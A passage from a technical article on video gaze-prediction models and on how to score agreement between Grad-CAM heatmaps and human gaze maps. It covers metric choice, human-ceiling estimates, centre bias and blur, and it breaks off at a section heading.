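In *Moving Forward with Video Saliency*, Agrawal, Wanner and colleagues (2026) repeated the LEDOV test with 13 models and a better estimate of the human ceiling. DeepGaze MR's share of the attainable gain fell to 56%, mainly because the estimated ceiling was higher. The best model, a video network called SalFoM, reached 75%. Its lead of only 19 percentage points over DeepGaze MR, which cannot represent motion, could mean that video models are poor at using motion or that LEDOV gives them little opportunity to use it.

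The gaze recordings suggested that LEDOV was at least part of the problem. Viewers tend to keep looking at the same part of the frame throughout a LEDOV video, so a gaze map from one frame contains nearly 30% of the information available about gaze on another frame.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore created SalTempto from HACS-Segments, a collection of videos covering 200 kinds of action. SalTempto has 224 one-minute clips, each showing an action with its lead-up and aftermath. Sixteen people watched without sound or a task. All of them saw the 20 evaluation clips, while each training clip had three viewers. In SalTempto, a gaze map from one frame predicts gaze on another frame about as badly as a uniform map does.

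The researchers trained SalFoM further on each collection. They also trained DeepGaze MR further on SalTempto, but for LEDOV they used the original version, which was already trained on it. They also ran SalFoM without motion information by filling its whole input with copies of the frame for which it had to predict gaze. The table gives the information gain in bits per fixation, with the share of the attainable gain in brackets.

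| | LEDOV | SalTempto |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze MR | 1.321 (56.0%) | 0.243 (13.0%) |
| SalFoM, one frame repeated | 1.515 (64.3%) | 0.609 (32.7%) |
| SalFoM | 1.775 (75.2%) | 1.090 (58.5%) |
| Estimated human ceiling | 2.359 (100%) | 1.864 (100%) |

On SalTempto, DeepGaze MR gave fixated points about 1.2 times the centre-bias density, on a geometric average. SalFoM gave 2.1 times, and the ceiling was 3.6 times. The percentages are uncertain because there were only 20 evaluation clips. The 95% interval is 0.8% to 25.2% for DeepGaze MR and 52.8% to 64.1% for SalFoM. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the models is not in doubt.

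Repeating the frame reduced SalFoM's information gain by 15% on LEDOV and 44% on SalTempto. Some of this loss could be an artefact, because SalFoM was not trained on frozen clips. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that even if the whole loss on LEDOV were an artefact, and an equally large artefact affected SalTempto, at least 0.22 bits of the loss on SalTempto would still come from missing temporal information. SalFoM with a repeated frame still beat DeepGaze MR on both collections, so part of its advantage comes from better features for single images.

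The scores without further training are more relevant to someone who wants to download a model and use it on action clips. DeepGaze MR, as trained on LEDOV, captured 0.7% of the attainable gain on one half of the evaluation clips and −5.9% on the other. A plain centre-bias map would have done as well or better. SalFoM captured 51% and 57% without any training on SalTempto, and the other eleven models captured between 5% and 45%. On DIEM, SalFoM captured about 54% compared with 22% for DeepGaze MR, so cuts are not a good enough reason to choose the static baseline over a strong video model.

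Agrawal and colleagues did not test DeepGaze II or DeepGaze IIE, the models that people are more likely to run frame by frame. The closest substitute is SalFoM with a repeated frame, which captured about a third of the attainable gain. An image model could do better or worse, but it probably would not reach the 93% that DeepGaze IIE reached on photographs.

### What the models miss

Agrawal and colleagues examined clips on which SalFoM scored far below the ceiling. They found the failures already known from LEDOV, along with three other habits of viewers that the models often missed.

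People keep looking at something after it disappears behind another object. In a workshop clip, viewers watched a hot metal rod held in a vice, and their gaze stayed there when a gloved hand passed in front of it, while SalFoM's prediction moved to the glove. Viewers are also slow to adjust when the scene changes. After a cut in a fencing video, they kept looking for a while at where the fencers had been, but the models' predictions jumped almost at once to the fencers' new positions. People also look ahead of moving objects. After a smash in a badminton clip, some viewers looked ahead of the shuttlecock, while the models predicted gaze mainly on the players.

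These examples come from a manual search, and nobody has counted how often each pattern occurs or how much of the remaining error it explains. But they show how a predicted gaze map can mislead a comparison with Grad-CAM. If a classifier's heatmap kept highlighting the hidden rod, it would match where viewers looked but score badly against SalFoM's map. The analyst would then blame the classifier for a mismatch caused by SalFoM's error in predicting gaze.

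Models also fail to predict an effect of the experiment itself. Each SalTempto clip began after a cross in the centre of the screen, so viewers' gaze stayed near the middle for about the first 15 frames. Someone watching the same clip online would not have just been looking at a cross. Many action classifiers take only 16 frames at a time, and if those are the opening frames, even recorded gaze may reflect the cross more than the action.

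### Free viewing and recognition

Even a perfect gaze model would predict where people look during free viewing, not while doing the classifier's task. In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) investigated what people are doing when they view a picture freely. They built a computer agent with blurred peripheral vision and trained it to choose fixations that would help it describe a scene. They trained other versions to classify the scene or find its smallest object, then compared the agents with 50 people who freely viewed 147 images for two seconds each.

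The agent that learned to describe scenes came closest to human viewers in how often it fixated people, text and various kinds of object. The agent that learned to classify scenes fixated people, text and objects important to the scene less often. Free viewing therefore seems more like working out what is going on in a scene than categorizing it. The evidence is indirect, because no human participants had to classify the images, and the categories were kinds of scene rather than actions. An action classifier could need the same details as a person trying to understand the scene, since the action is often what is going on.

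In the same study, DeepGaze did best on two standard measures of how well a map locates fixations, as expected of a model trained on human gaze. But it predicted more fixations on people, text and important objects than the participants made. If it does the same on video, its warm patch on the guitarist's face will somewhat overstate how much people look there, even in free viewing.

The mismatch is clearer when the task is demanding. *Predicting human visuomotor behaviour in a driving task* compares drivers' gaze with two older models that have no information about the task. One responds to features such as colour and contrast, and the other is a centre bias. Both predicted significantly fewer fixations on the car ahead than the drivers made, although following that car was part of the drivers' task. DeepGaze predicts free viewing much better than both models, but it also has no information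 about the task.

Most viewers in the gaze recordings for Hollywood-2 (film scenes) and UCF-Sports were trying to recognise the action. Agrawal and colleagues excluded both collections from their comparison, partly because they wanted gaze from free viewing. The recognition task is an advantage for a comparison with an action classifier, since a gaze model trained on these recordings would be closer to the classifier's task. Its predictions might not generalise to video of a guitarist on a stage, because each collection covers only one kind of material.

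### Predicted instead of recorded gaze

A predicted gaze map has some advantages over a recorded one. With few viewers, a recorded map is patchy, and one person's odd fixation can produce a warm spot. A gaze model has learned from many viewers and images, so its map is smoother. For some photographs, DeepGaze II predicted a held-out viewer's fixations better than the other viewers' fixations did. For photographs like those it trained on, its prediction may be a better guide to where the next viewer will look than a recording of two or three people.

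The case for prediction is much weaker on action clips, where an average score can obscure large errors on particular frames. SalFoM fell short of the ceiling by 0.77 bits on the average SalTempto frame, but by at least 2.4 bits on the worst 5% of frames. On those frames, the density it predicted where people looked was less than a fifth of the ceiling's. Nothing in the predicted map identifies these frames. A single map also represents every viewer and leaves out how long they look. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) found that leaving out how long people look matters more for some groups than for others.

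An analyst can check the gaze model by recording where a few viewers look in a sample of the clips and calculating the model's information gain over the centre bias. If the gain is close to zero, as it was for DeepGaze MR on SalTempto before further training, a low agreement score between the model's predictions and Grad-CAM is almost no evidence that the classifier's heatmap differs from human gaze.

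## Scoring the agreement between two heatmaps

An agreement score depends on the formula and on how the heatmaps are preprocessed, so the same two maps can look very similar on one score and opposite on another.

### Preparing the maps

A Grad-CAM grid may have only 7 by 7 cells, while a gaze map has a value for every pixel. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compare attribution maps with recorded gaze and prepare both kinds of map in four steps. They enlarge the map to the size of the image, set negative values to zero, rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, and divide it by its total so that the values sum to one. If $S$ is the enlarged map without its negative values, the finished map at pixel $u$ is

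$$P(u) = \frac{S(u)-\min S}{\sum_v \big(S(v)-\min S\big)}.$$

Each step discards information. Removing the negative values is hard to avoid, because a gaze map has none to compare them with. Dividing by the total removes information about how strong the evidence was. If a Grad-CAM map is zero everywhere, its total is zero and the division is undefined, so an analyst has to leave that clip out and should report how often this happened.

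Another option is to shrink the gaze map instead of enlarging the attribution map. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) asked people to sharpen the parts of a blurred picture that would help them answer a question about it, then scaled the resulting human maps and the networks' maps to 14 by 14 cells. For Grad-CAM, shrinking the gaze map avoids counting thousands of interpolated pixels as separate measurements.

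### Scores that compare two maps

Suppose a strip of one frame has four cells, containing the guitar, the strumming hand, the player's shoulder and the player's face. The Grad-CAM map is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the gaze map is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). In the formulas below, $P$ is the Grad-CAM map, $Q$ is the gaze map, and each sums to one over $n$ cells.

The simplest score selects the highest-valued cells in each map, then divides the number of cells selected in both maps by the number selected in at least one. For two four-cell maps whose top two cells don't overlap, the score is 0 when the top two cells are selected, 0.5 with the top three, and 1 with all four. The score therefore means little unless the threshold is also given. It also ignores differences in value among the selected cells.

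Histogram similarity needs no threshold. It adds up the smaller of the two values in each cell:

$$\mathrm{SIM} = \sum_i \min(P_i, Q_i).$$

In the example, the score is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls quickly when a map misses places where people looked. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, deleted a random quarter of the warm pixels from real gaze maps and compared the resulting maps with the originals. Histogram similarity fell 33% of the way from a perfect score to chance, while Pearson correlation fell 15%. Grad-CAM sets many cells to zero, which is likely to lower its score in the same way.

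Pearson correlation measures whether the two maps rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (P_i-\frac{1}{n})(Q_i-\frac{1}{n})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (P_i-\frac{1}{n})^2\,\sum_i (Q_i-\frac{1}{n})^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying a map by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the coefficient. It penalises extra heat and missing heat equally, so a low value does not show which occurred. In the example it is −1, because the gaze map falls wherever the Grad-CAM map rises.

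Rank correlation applies the same formula to the cells' ranks instead of their values. Das and colleagues chose it because a single setting can make a network's map more peaked or more diffuse without changing the order of its cells. However, the order of low-valued cells counts as much as the order of high-valued ones, and most of a frame usually has low values.

Jensen-Shannon similarity treats the maps as probability distributions and compares each with their average, $M_i = \frac{1}{2}(P_i+Q_i)$:

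$$\mathrm{JSS} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The score runs from 0, when the maps have no warm cells in common, to 1, when they are identical. In the example, the average map is 0.25 in every cell, and the score is about 0.85. Chi-square similarity, $1-\sum_i (P_i-Q_i)^2/(P_i+Q_i)$, behaves similarly but can fall as low as −1.

A related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\sum_i Q_i\log(Q_i/P_i)$, compares the maps directly rather than with their average. It is a poor choice for Grad-CAM because it becomes infinite if the attribution map is zero anywhere the gaze map is not, unless the software adds a small constant. In Bylinskii and colleagues' test, deleting a quarter of the warm pixels was enough to make the score worse than chance.

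All these scores compare the maps cell by cell, so heat that misses the face by one cell counts the same as heat on the far side of the stage. Earth mover's distance also measures how far apart the heat is. To calculate it, multiply each amount of heat moved by the distance it moves, add up the results, and take the smallest total that turns one map into the other. In the example it is 1.0, the same as moving all the heat by one cell.

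### Scores that use fixations

Two common scores use the individual fixations. Normalised scanpath saliency subtracts the attribution map's mean $\mu_P$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_P$, and averages the result over the $N$ fixated places $x_f$:

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_f)-\mu_P}{\sigma_P}.$$

Chance is 0, and a score of 1 means that people looked at places one standard deviation warmer than the map's average.

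The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the heatmap has a higher value at a random fixation than at a random comparison pixel, with ties counted as half. Chance level is 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the values, and it hardly falls when a map has faint heat in many wrong places. Shuffled AUC takes the comparison points from fixations on other images or clips, so a map no longer scores well just for having heat near the center.

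If ten fixations fall on the four cells in proportion to the gaze map, the Grad-CAM map has an NSS of −0.45 and an AUC of 0.375. Even the gaze map would have an AUC of only 0.625, because some fixations fall on its lower-valued cells.

A predicted gaze map contains no fixations, so Ayyar and colleagues create fixation points by thresholding a smoothed gaze map. Both scores then depend on the threshold. An analyst can avoid using a threshold by weighting each cell by its predicted density. This gives the expected scores if viewers behave as the gaze model predicts. In the example, both scores match those from the ten fixations.

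The table shows the whole example. The third column repeats the comparison with the same fixations after subtracting each map's smallest value and rescaling, as in Stefani and colleagues' procedure. The last column scores a flat map, with 0.25 in every cell, against the original gaze map.

| Score | Grad-CAM and gaze | After subtracting the minimum | Flat map and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of top two cells | 0 | 0 | undefined |
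| Histogram similarity | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Chi-square similarity | 0.60 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| Jensen-Shannon similarity | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Pearson correlation | −1 | −1 | undefined |
| Rank correlation | −1 | −1 | undefined |
| NSS | −0.45 | −0.45 | undefined |
| AUC | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.85 mostly reflects that both maps in the example are fairly flat. A flat map, which contains no information about where anyone looked, scores 0.96. Subtracting the minimum also sharply lowers the three distribution scores, although it doesn't change the order of the cells.

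The ranking of real gaze models can also depend on the score. On ten SalTempto clips, Agrawal and colleagues found that the gaze model TMFI-Net beat a version of another model, UniformerSal, on NSS (2.72 against 2.46) but lost on Pearson correlation (0.44 against 0.47). *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) helps explain such reversals. It derives the best map for each score from a model's predicted density, and these maps differ so much that no single map can do well on all the scores.

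Many studies report several scores. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which compares transformers' attention with human fixations, uses Pearson correlation, NSS, AUC, Kullback-Leibler divergence and histogram similarity. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend NSS or Pearson correlation for maps that are not meant as probabilities. Grad-CAM maps are not meant as probabilities, so correlation is the safer choice for a study that reports only one score.

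### Three networks and three kinds of image

Stefani and colleagues show how much the choice of score matters with real maps. They compared a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, a state-space network related to VideoMamba. None of the networks had any gaze data in training. The researchers used three collections of still images with recorded gaze:

- **Birds:** 25 people without expertise in birds compared two species, then had three seconds to classify a photograph of one of them.
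- **Chest X-rays:** one radiologist read 1,083 images, of which 107 formed the test set.
- **Faces:** 20 people freely viewed 120 photographs of happy, sad and neutral faces for three seconds each.

For ResNet-50, the team compared Grad-CAM with two methods that weight the feature maps without gradients. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and measures the resulting class score, while Ablation-CAM switches each feature map off and measures how far the score drops. For the other two networks, they used versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. They also tested a "frozen" transformer, in which training changed only the final classifier and the class token.

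Each cell of the table gives the Jensen-Shannon similarity to gaze on the test images, followed by the Pearson correlation.

| Network and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM | 0.60 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
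| Transformer, LRP | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| Frozen transformer, LRP | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.65 / −0.04 | 0.44 / 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba, LRP | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.82 / −0.01 | 0.36 / −0.11 |

On birds and faces, the two scores mostly agree. On chest X-rays, Vision Mamba's map has the highest Jensen-Shannon similarity in the table but almost no correlation with the radiologist's gaze. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the map highlights the right region but doesn't show how much each part of it matters.

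The correlation makes that unlikely. It covers every pixel, so if both maps were warm in the same small region and cold elsewhere, that contrast alone would make it clearly positive. Two maps spread thinly over most of the image would produce high similarity without correlation, as in the four-cell example. The study gives no score for a flat map, so it is unclear how close to 0.82 such a map would score. The 0.82 figure is also less stable than the others, since it was 0.74 on the training images.

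The frozen transformer shows the same pattern. On chest X-rays, it matches gaze better than the fully trained transformer on Jensen-Shannon similarity (0.65 against 0.48), though it classifies fewer images correctly (73.8% against 81.3%). Stefani and colleagues suggest that freezing preserves features that give more meaningful explanations. But the frozen transformer's correlation with gaze is lower than the fully trained one's, and on birds and faces it does worse on both scores. Vision Mamba, which they also trained with nearly all its weights fixed, was the least accurate network on the X-rays, at 63.6%. On faces it was 97.2% accurate and had the lowest agreement with gaze.

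The attribution method affects similarity to gaze as much as the network does. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM heatmaps for the same decisions by the same ResNet-50 differ by 0.19 in their similarity to gaze on X-rays, slightly more than the 0.17 difference between the two transformers. Because this comparison across networks also changes the method, it cannot separate the two effects.

### The human ceiling

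People viewing the same scene look at different places, so a heatmap's score should be reported alongside the human ceiling, which is how well people's gaze maps agree with each other. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the gaze of 49 people describing photographs and estimated the ceiling by correlating each person's map with every other person's. The average rank correlation was 0.27 in one task and 0.25 in the other. In the first task, the attention map of an image-captioning network reached 0.24, or 89% of the ceiling.

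Das and colleagues found much higher agreement between people, 0.62, when they compared on a coarse grid the regions that people had sharpened. The correlation of 0.136 that Selvaraju and colleagues reported for Grad-CAM is about a fifth of that. The two figures for human agreement differ so much that a raw correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree on the same data.

A model can, however, score higher than the agreement between pairs of people. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) presents a network that learned to imitate the maps from Das and colleagues' study. Its maps agreed with people's maps better than people's maps agreed with one another, by 0.045. This is possible because each person's map combines a shared pattern with individual quirks. When two people's maps are compared, both sets of quirks lower the agreement,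 whereas a model that produces only the shared pattern loses agreement only to the quirks of the person it is compared with.

If the quirks are independent and equally large, and two people's maps correlate at $c$, the shared pattern correlates with each person's map at $\sqrt{c}$. For Christian and colleagues' 0.27, this would be about 0.52. With that as the maximum, the captioning network would reach less than half of it instead of 89%. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but it shows how much a percentage can depend on how the maximum is defined.

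Bylinskii and colleagues measured how well the fixations of one group of viewers predicted those of another group of the same size, for groups of 1 to 19 people, and extrapolated the trend to infinitely large groups. A single viewer's map predicted the other viewers' fixations with an NSS of 1.65 and an AUC of 0.80, and the estimated limits for infinitely large groups were 3.29 and 0.92.

The usual method today leaves out one viewer at a time. Software builds a gaze map from everyone else, scores it on the missing viewer's fixations, and averages the results over all viewers. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, show that the result depends heavily on how the map is built. Most researchers place a blurred spot of fixed width on each fixation. With about 15 viewers, the spots are too wide where fixations cluster, as on a face, and too narrow where they are scattered.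 The new method combines four maps:

$$p(x) = w_1\,p_{\text{viewers}}(x) + w_2\,b(x) + w_3\,u(x) + w_4\,p_{\text{model}}(x).$$

The first map uses narrow spots in dense areas and wide ones in sparse areas. The others are the centre bias $b$, a flat map $u$ and the prediction of a gaze model. For each image, the software chooses the settings and weights that best predict where the left-out viewers look.

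On the COCO-Freeview photographs, the old ceiling was 0.87 bits of information gain per fixation, and the best gaze model exceeded it at 1.07. The new ceiling is 1.14, so the same model went from 123% of the ceiling to 94%. Scoring a viewer on a map that includes that viewer's own fixations causes the opposite error and overestimates the ceiling. In a test on photographs from MIT1003, this raised the estimate by 0.30 to 0.35 bits, because the map had high values at every fixation being scored.

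The ceiling is much harder to estimate for video because each viewer contributes only about 30 milliseconds of gaze per frame. On LEDOV, the new method raised the ceiling from 2.00 to 3.05 bits relative to a flat map. In the later SalTempto study, a version of the method that included a stronger gaze model, SalFoM, reached 3.6 to 3.7 bits. A percentage of the ceiling on video therefore soon becomes outdated as estimates of the ceiling improve, so a study should also report the raw score.

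A better gaze map changes the human ceiling. It also changes the classifier's histogram similarity and correlation scores, which are computed from the map, and so can change how networks rank. The classifier's NSS and AUC scores stay the same because they use the recorded fixations. If the gaze map is only a prediction, there is no left-out viewer from which to compute a human ceiling, but recordings made to check the gaze model on a sample of clips can supply one.

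### From frames to clips

An analyst can score a clip in three ways: score each frame and average the results, normalize each set of maps to sum to one over the whole clip and score the two sets, or average each set over time and score the two resulting still images.

Suppose the gaze map is entirely on the guitarist in both frames of a two-frame clip, and the Grad-CAM values are 4 and 2 there and zero elsewhere. If each frame is normalised separately to sum to one, the histogram similarity is 1 in both. If the two frames are normalised together as a block, Grad-CAM has two thirds of its heat in the first frame and the gaze map has half, so the similarity falls to 0.83. Grad-CAM can give one frame more weight than another, but the gaze map has the same total in every frame because viewers are always looking somewhere. The block score therefore penalises a network for relying on one decisive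 moment, even if people were looking at the place it relied on.

Scoring frame by frame avoids this penalty but gives an unimportant frame as much weight as the decisive one. It also fails for any frame where the Grad-CAM map is all zeros. Averaging over time is the riskiest option. If the heatmap moves from the guitarist to the drummer while gaze moves from the drummer to the guitarist, the maps never coincide, yet their averages are identical and score 1. Frame-by-frame scores are the best default for testing whether a network "looks where people look", with the block score as a separate check on timing.

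Frames also give a misleading impression of how much evidence there is. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second yields 300 scores, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same picture, a single fixation can last through several of them, and one time step of Grad-CAM may cover eight. If the scores of any two frames in a clip have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ frames are worth only

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

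independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 300 frames are worth about 3.3. An analyst who treats them as independent would report an error margin almost ten times too small. Skipping frames does not solve the problem, because even distant frames share the same scene, the same viewers and often the same failure of the gaze model.

The remedy is to average scores within each clip and treat the clips as the sample. The SalTempto study gives every clip equal weight, so long clips do not dominate. It calculates error margins by leaving out one clip at a time and measuring how much the average changes. When two models are scored on the same clips, it applies this method to the difference between their scores, which removes variation from clips that are hard for both. On LEDOV, the 95% intervals for DeepGaze MR and SalFoM were each about 0.3 bits wide, while the interval for their difference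 was only 0.16 bits wide. Comparing two classifiers' agreement with gaze on the same clips would narrow the interval in a similar way.

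## Agreement that comes from the centre, from blur or from shared features

A heatmap can match a gaze map for reasons that have little to do with how the network or the viewers interpreted the clip. If the player in the guitar clip stands near the middle of the frame, fills much of it and is the only thing moving, almost any map that highlights the player will score well. An analyst can check for this by scoring a simpler map, such as a warm spot in the middle of the frame, against the same gaze map and seeing how much higher Grad-CAM scores.

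### The middle of the frame

People look near the middle of a picture whatever it shows. Mairon and Ben-Shahar (2025) review the possible causes in *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display*. Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, people tend to look at the centres of objects and straight ahead, and most experiments begin with a marker in the middle of the screen. To separate the effect of the picture's centre from that of the screen's centre, they showed 20 students 360 photographs on a large display. Each photograph appeared to the left or right of a marker, which was in one of nine places. The students' first few fixations still tended towards the centre of the photograph, although its distance from the marker also mattered. People watching a clip in a small window at the side of a web page would therefore probably show the same bias.

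Camera operators add to the effect in video. *Compressed-domain visual saliency models* (2016) describes a plain spot in the middle of every frame as a surprisingly powerful predictor of gaze, assuming that the camera operator tries to keep the subject there.

Gaze models learn to favour the centre from their training data. Sirotkina tested how well four properties of each location in 83 news images explained DeepGaze IIE's maps. Closeness to the centre had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.43, compared with 0.08 for contrast and 0.05 for the presence of a person. The four properties together explained only 21% of the variation, so the maps also depend on much else. Since Mänttäri and colleagues found that I3D's Grad-CAM heat was often in the middle too, the two kinds of map can agree on many clips regardless of what happens in them.

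Sirotkina also compared gaze models with a centre map, a heatmap with the same warm spot in the middle for every image. In the main sample, 2,993 US adults viewed news images at home for five seconds each while their webcams recorded their gaze. The table gives the AUC and the shuffled AUC, which corrects for centre bias. UNISAL is a gaze model for both images and video. The last row gives the scores for a map of other viewers' gaze.

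| | News images | News images, centre-corrected | MIT1003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 0.715 | 0.502 | 0.828 |
| DeepGaze IIE | 0.692 | 0.534 | 0.905 |
| UNISAL | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.878 |
| Other viewers | 0.735 | 0.547 | 0.912 |

On the news images, the centre map beat all six gaze models in the study, but correcting for the centre reversed the order. The webcams had a median error of 3.7 degrees, compared with 0.8 in the laboratory, but the centre map also led among the tenth of viewers whose gaze the webcams recorded most accurately.

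Centre bias can also lower agreement. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) compared Grad-CAM with recorded gaze on photographs and found the least similarity for landscapes. People looked towards the middle even when nothing informative was there, while Grad-CAM showed no centre bias and usually highlighted a single area elsewhere.

### Different viewers

The choice of viewers matters less than the tendency to look at the centre. Sirotkina compared groups by age, race and political views, and found that they differed more in how long they looked than in where. In the main comparisons, groups differed by at most 7% in the share of their fixations that fell in the quarter of the image DeepGaze IIE ranked highest, and by 6% to 23% in the time per fixation. The largest difference was between museum visitors aged 75 or older and those aged 19 to 34.

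The webcam results on timing are less certain. Black viewers' fixations were 12% longer than White viewers' when Sirotkina measured from the start of one fixation to the start of the next, but 0.9% shorter when the measurement ended at the last recorded position of each fixation.

Gaze maps are scaled to sum to one, so a group that looks longer at every place by the same proportion produces the same map as any other group. The map changes only if the extra time goes to particular places, such as text, which received 6.4% of viewing time from museum visitors aged 3 to 6 and 21.6% from young adults. For most clips, a low agreement score is therefore unlikely to result from having recorded the wrong age group.

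### Removing the centre from a score

Partial correlation estimates how far two maps agree beyond what a third map explains. If $r_{GP}$ is the correlation between Grad-CAM and gaze, and $r_{GC}$ and $r_{PC}$ are their correlations with the centre map, then

$$r_{GP\cdot C} = \frac{r_{GP}-r_{GC}\,r_{PC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GC}^2)(1-r_{PC}^2)}}.$$

If Grad-CAM and gaze correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with the centre map at 0.7, their partial correlation controlling for the centre map is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02. The centre would then account for nearly all the agreement.

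Christian and colleagues applied this correction in their captioning study, which used attention weights instead of Grad-CAM. They made their centre map by averaging the gaze on all the other photographs. When the task was to describe the whole scene, the centre map reached 94% of the human ceiling, more than any of the four networks they trained. Their best network reached 89%, which fell to 54% after the correction. Molmo, a much larger model that handles images and text, fell only from 94% to 89%. The two models' uncorrected scores were similar, although Molmo's map depended much more on the particular photograph.

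The effect can be even larger when a single object fills the picture. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) studied networks that choose a sequence of places to inspect in small pictures of single objects. A policy of always inspecting the centre had an NSS of 1.15 against human gaze, while the trained networks listed in the paper scored between 0.29 and 0.44. On AUC, the centre policy scored 0.65 and the networks scored 0.65 to 0.69.

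They correct for this with a score that places each result on a scale from a policy of always looking at a corner to a human reference, then subtracts the result for the centre policy. The score includes a small bonus for human-like movement. The most accurate network scored 0.006 and the most human-like one 0.029. These numbers look smaller than they should because the human reference compares each person's sequence with itself, which no other person could match. In *EVA*, a second 2026 paper by the same team, DeepGaze IIE scored only 0.039 on these pictures, even though it was trained on human gaze.

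Correcting for the centre can also remove real agreement. If the guitarist is in the middle of the frame, the network may rely on that region and people look at it because the guitarist is there, but a corrected score includes little of this agreement. Studies should therefore report the raw score as well.

### Placing a score between the baseline and the ceiling

An agreement score is easier to interpret as a share of the distance from a baseline to the human ceiling. If $s$ is the score, $b$ the baseline and $c$ the ceiling, the share is

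$$\frac{s-b}{c-b}.$$

On MIT1003, DeepGaze IIE's AUC of 0.905 is 99% of the ceiling of 0.912. The centre map scores 0.828, so DeepGaze IIE covers (0.905 − 0.828)/(0.912 − 0.828), or 92%, of the gap between the centre map and the ceiling. On the news images, DeepGaze IIE's score of 0.692 is 94% of the ceiling of 0.735, but its share of the gap is −115% because it did worse than the centre map. With the centre-corrected scores, the share is 71%.

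Even the 92% is probably too high. DeepGaze IIE was trained on MIT1003, which gave it an advantage on these images. The ceiling is also uncertain, because only 15 people viewed the images and because older methods underestimate it, as Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Raising the Ceiling*. If a better estimate put the AUC ceiling for MIT1003 at 0.93, DeepGaze IIE's share would fall to 75%.

In Sirotkina's data, the ceiling rises with the number of viewers. On 35 of the news images, a map of 8 people's gaze predicted other viewers' gaze with a centre-corrected AUC of 0.533, and a map of 256 people's gaze did so with 0.550. DeepGaze IIE scored 0.536 and the centre map 0.502. DeepGaze IIE therefore covered 110% of the distance from the centre map to the 8-viewer ceiling, but 71% of the distance to the 256-viewer ceiling. An analyst who places Grad-CAM on this scale should report the score, the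 baseline, the ceiling and the number of viewers, so that readers can recalculate these percentages.

### Coarse and smooth maps

Blurring two maps can make them agree better without adding any information. Suppose a strip of four cells has all its Grad-CAM heat in the second cell, (0, 1, 0, 0), and all its predicted gaze in the third, (0, 0, 1, 0). The maps' histogram similarity is 0 and their Pearson correlation is −0.33. If a blur leaves half of each cell's value in place and moves a quarter to each neighbour, the maps become (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The similarity rises to 0.5 and the correlation to 0.

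Some of this increase is justified. Eye trackers have errors, and people see a little around the point they fixate, so a near miss shouldn't count as a complete miss. But the analyst chooses the width of the blur. Christian and colleagues tried eleven widths on their networks' attention maps. They chose the best width on 160 photographs and scored it on the other 40, repeating this until every photograph had been used for testing. Blurring raised every network's agreement with gaze by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the ceiling. One network rose from 60% to 75% of the ceiling, but the ranking of the four networks did not change.

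The best network's map was already almost flat, with its weight spread over about 195 of 196 cells, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The map still scored well because rank correlation is not affected by such differences in spread. A high rank correlation therefore does not mean that a network concentrates on the same few places as people do.

Coarse maps also make chance agreement more likely on a single clip. For two unrelated maps with $k$ independent cells, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about

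$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k-1}}.$$

If the cells of a 7 by 7 grid are independent, the correlation between two unrelated maps has a standard deviation of 0.14, so about one unrelated pair in twenty would have a correlation above 0.28 or below −0.28. Neighbouring cells usually have similar values, which widens the spread. Treating the 50,176 pixels of an enlarged map as independent would give a standard deviation of 0.004 and make almost any correlation look significant.

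A simple control is to mirror the heatmap from left to right and score it again. The mirrored map is just as smooth and its heat is just as far from the centre, but on the wrong side. This works poorly when the subject of the clip, such as a guitarist, is exactly in the middle of the frame. Scoring the original heatmap against gaze on another clip avoids that problem.

### One large object or moving body

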